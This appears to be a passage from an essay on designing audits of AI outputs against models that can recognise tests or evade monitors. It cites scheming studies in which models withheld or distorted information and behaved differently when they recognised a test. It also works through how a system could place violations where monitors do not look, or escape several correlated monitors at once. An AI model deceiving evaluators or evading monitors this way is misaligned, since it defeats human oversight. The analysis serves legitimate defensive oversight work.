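A system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early attempt with the evaluation group Apollo Research to train models not to withhold or distort information. In tests, o3's rate of such covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results.

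If the trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and recognition played no part in the original 13 percent, then its true rate depends on how many tests it recognises. If it recognises half of them, the true rate is 0.8 percent, still a large improvement. If it recognises nine in ten, the true rate is 4 percent. Recognition could explain the whole fall only if the model recognised 97 percent of the tests. Test awareness therefore casts more doubt on the exact rate than on the improvement.

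The prospect of monitoring can also change how a model writes its reasoning. In the March study, telling models they were being monitored raised their control over their reasoning by up to four percentage points, according to The Decoder, and telling them they were being tested had a slightly stronger effect. These effects were small, but the models were older than Astra. In its September guidelines, OpenAI says developers should track whether models recognise tests and set blocking thresholds for such recognition, The Indian Express reports.

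If a system can tell which outputs the monitor reads, dividing audits between flagged and unflagged outputs isn't enough. Suppose the monitor reads a quarter of the outputs and the system puts all its violations in the rest. Reviewers who sample only outputs the monitor read and cleared will then find no violations. The random sample has to include outputs the monitor never read.

Reviewers also need to choose their sample after the system has finished its work. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) analyses a company that knows which of its decisions an auditor checked. Suppose the company accepts half the applicants in each of two groups of 500, and the auditor certifies it as fair after checking 50 of the 1,000 decisions. The company can then switch to a model that agrees with the old one on those 50 applicants and treats the others differently. By the paper's formula, the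 gap between the two groups' acceptance rates can then reach 90 percentage points, even if the auditor chose the 50 as well as possible. An AI system that recognises its tests can likewise behave well on them and differently on the rest of its work.

### Average and worst case

A developer often won't know whether training has defeated the score. In the running example, relying on the score finds 12 violations if it works and 0.25 if violations always avoid a high score. The uniform rule finds 1 on average either way. If π is the chance that the score has been defeated, relying on it finds more on average as long as

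12(1 − π) + 0.25π > 1,

which holds until π reaches about 94 percent. The threshold is so high because the score finds 11 more violations than the uniform rule when it works and only 0.75 fewer when it doesn't.

An auditor who cares only about the worst case ignores these odds and chooses the uniform rule, because 1 is more than 0.25. This choice is less cautious than it may seem, because counting violations treats them all as equally harmful. If violations under a defeated score do 20 times as much damage as others, the break-even chance falls from 94 percent to about 42 percent, and if they do 100 times as much, it falls to about 13 percent.

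The average also requires a value for π, and no developer has seen enough defeated scores to estimate it well. π may also depend on the audit rule. If the same verdicts are used to choose audits and to train the system, relying on them more heavily makes them more likely to be defeated.

Verma and colleagues cite a theorem that an auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot do better than uniform sampling if the model is flexible enough. The theorem covers the worst case, an unrestricted opponent, so it doesn't show that targeting fails against a typical system. Verma and colleagues' own method of choosing audits left ordinary classifiers less room for manipulation than random selection did.

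The auditor can also split his 50 audits between the highest-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest. The table assumes the system produces 1,000 outputs a week, 20 of which are violations.

| Audits reserved for a random sample | Found per week if the score works | Found per week if it is defeated | Average weeks to the first finding if it is defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
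| 10 | 10.6 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Uniform rule | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

(Reserving ten audits doesn't help in the defeated case because only 38 outputs still score high, which leaves 12 audits for the others anyway.)

The last column matters because one finding can be enough to correct every copy of a model. If the score works, an auditor who reads the ten most suspicious outputs will almost certainly find a violation in the first week, even if he draws the other 40 at random. If the score is defeated, those 40 random audits cut the average wait for a first finding from 4.5 weeks to 1.7. When the score works, drawing those 40 at random loses about six findings a week. That loss may not matter much if the findings would all have exposed the same fault, but it matters more if each violation has a different cause.

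### What a guaranteed minimum buys

A guaranteed minimum audit rate gives every unflagged output at least a fixed chance of review, however many flags arrive that week. Without the guarantee, false alarms can crowd out the random reviews. In the defeated case, another 12 false alarms would use up the 12 audits left for low-scoring outputs, and the auditor would find no violations. If he has reserved ten audits for those outputs, he still finds about 0.2 violations a week.

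A minimum rate of 1 percent requires 9.5 audits a week in the example. These audits are unlikely to find a disguised violation in any single week, but over ten weeks with 20 disguised violations each, they have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. Because the auditor knows the rate, he can also use the findings to estimate how many violations the monitor misses.

If findings lead to penalties, a minimum rate m also lowers the value of a disguised violation to at most g − (g + F)m − c. With a c of 0.5, a 1 percent minimum lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.45, while a 10 percent minimum lowers it to zero. Discovering a failed monitor therefore takes a much lower minimum than deterrence does. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti make a similar point about applicants who can fake their details. Of two groups with identical costs, one may fake and the other improve honestly because the institutions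 they face check their claims differently. How easily a monitor's score can be exploited likewise depends partly on what happens to low-scoring outputs.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company checks its monitors, along with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. A minimum rate for such audits doesn't guarantee any detection of violations that reviewers can't recognise, because the effective audit rate for those violations is zero.

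### Where the comparison with taxpayers breaks down

A taxpayer chooses to hide something and pays for each disguise, whereas training may lead an AI system to disguise its violations without anyone intending it. Training also needs to find a disguise only once. If finding it sacrifices as much reward as 100 violations would bring, and the finished system uses it 10,000 times, the average loss per violation is only 0.01 of the reward from one violation. The loss per violation stays high only if the disguise also makes each violation slower or less effective.

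Unlike a tax authority, which can't retrain taxpayers to keep clearer records, a developer can change how its AI system is trained. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, the method improved monitoring in every case. These models were test cases built for research, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a frontier system.

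The cost of escaping a flag can also change with each new model. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not deceptive enough to invalidate the company's safety evidence, but that judgement doesn't automatically apply to its successors. If the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the number of audits needed for deterrence in the first table rises from 29 to 105.

Past trends are a poor guide to these changes. In the March study, one common form of reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports OpenAI research in which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase that control. It also found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. Both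 measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that its models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

A developer therefore has to measure monitorability again for each model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company does this during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses certain capability limits. The test for the first limit would focus on monitorability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce it.

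Outsiders will get some chance to check whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research is to assess both questions, which together cover much of what determines the shaping cost. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its published reports, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

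An AI system's outputs can also all change at once. Suppose each of the 12 high-scoring violators has a 10 percent chance of learning to avoid a flag. If they are taxpayers who learn separately, the auditor finds about 10.8 violations a week and almost never fewer than 8. If they are copies of one model, there is a 90 percent chance that he finds 12 every week and a 10 percent chance that he finds almost none until someone fixes the monitor or replaces the model. The average is the same, but with copies, the auditor can't count on other violators' mistakes to reveal the problem.

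OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any single one. If a new model has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping each of three monitors, it has a 0.1 percent chance of escaping all of them. But if any change in its behaviour that fools one monitor also fools the other two, the chance is still 10 percent.

A new model can change every output at once, so it makes sense to do more random reviews just after a release. A developer with 50 reviews a week could start with 40 random ones and move some back to flagged outputs as the random reviews continue to find no problems.
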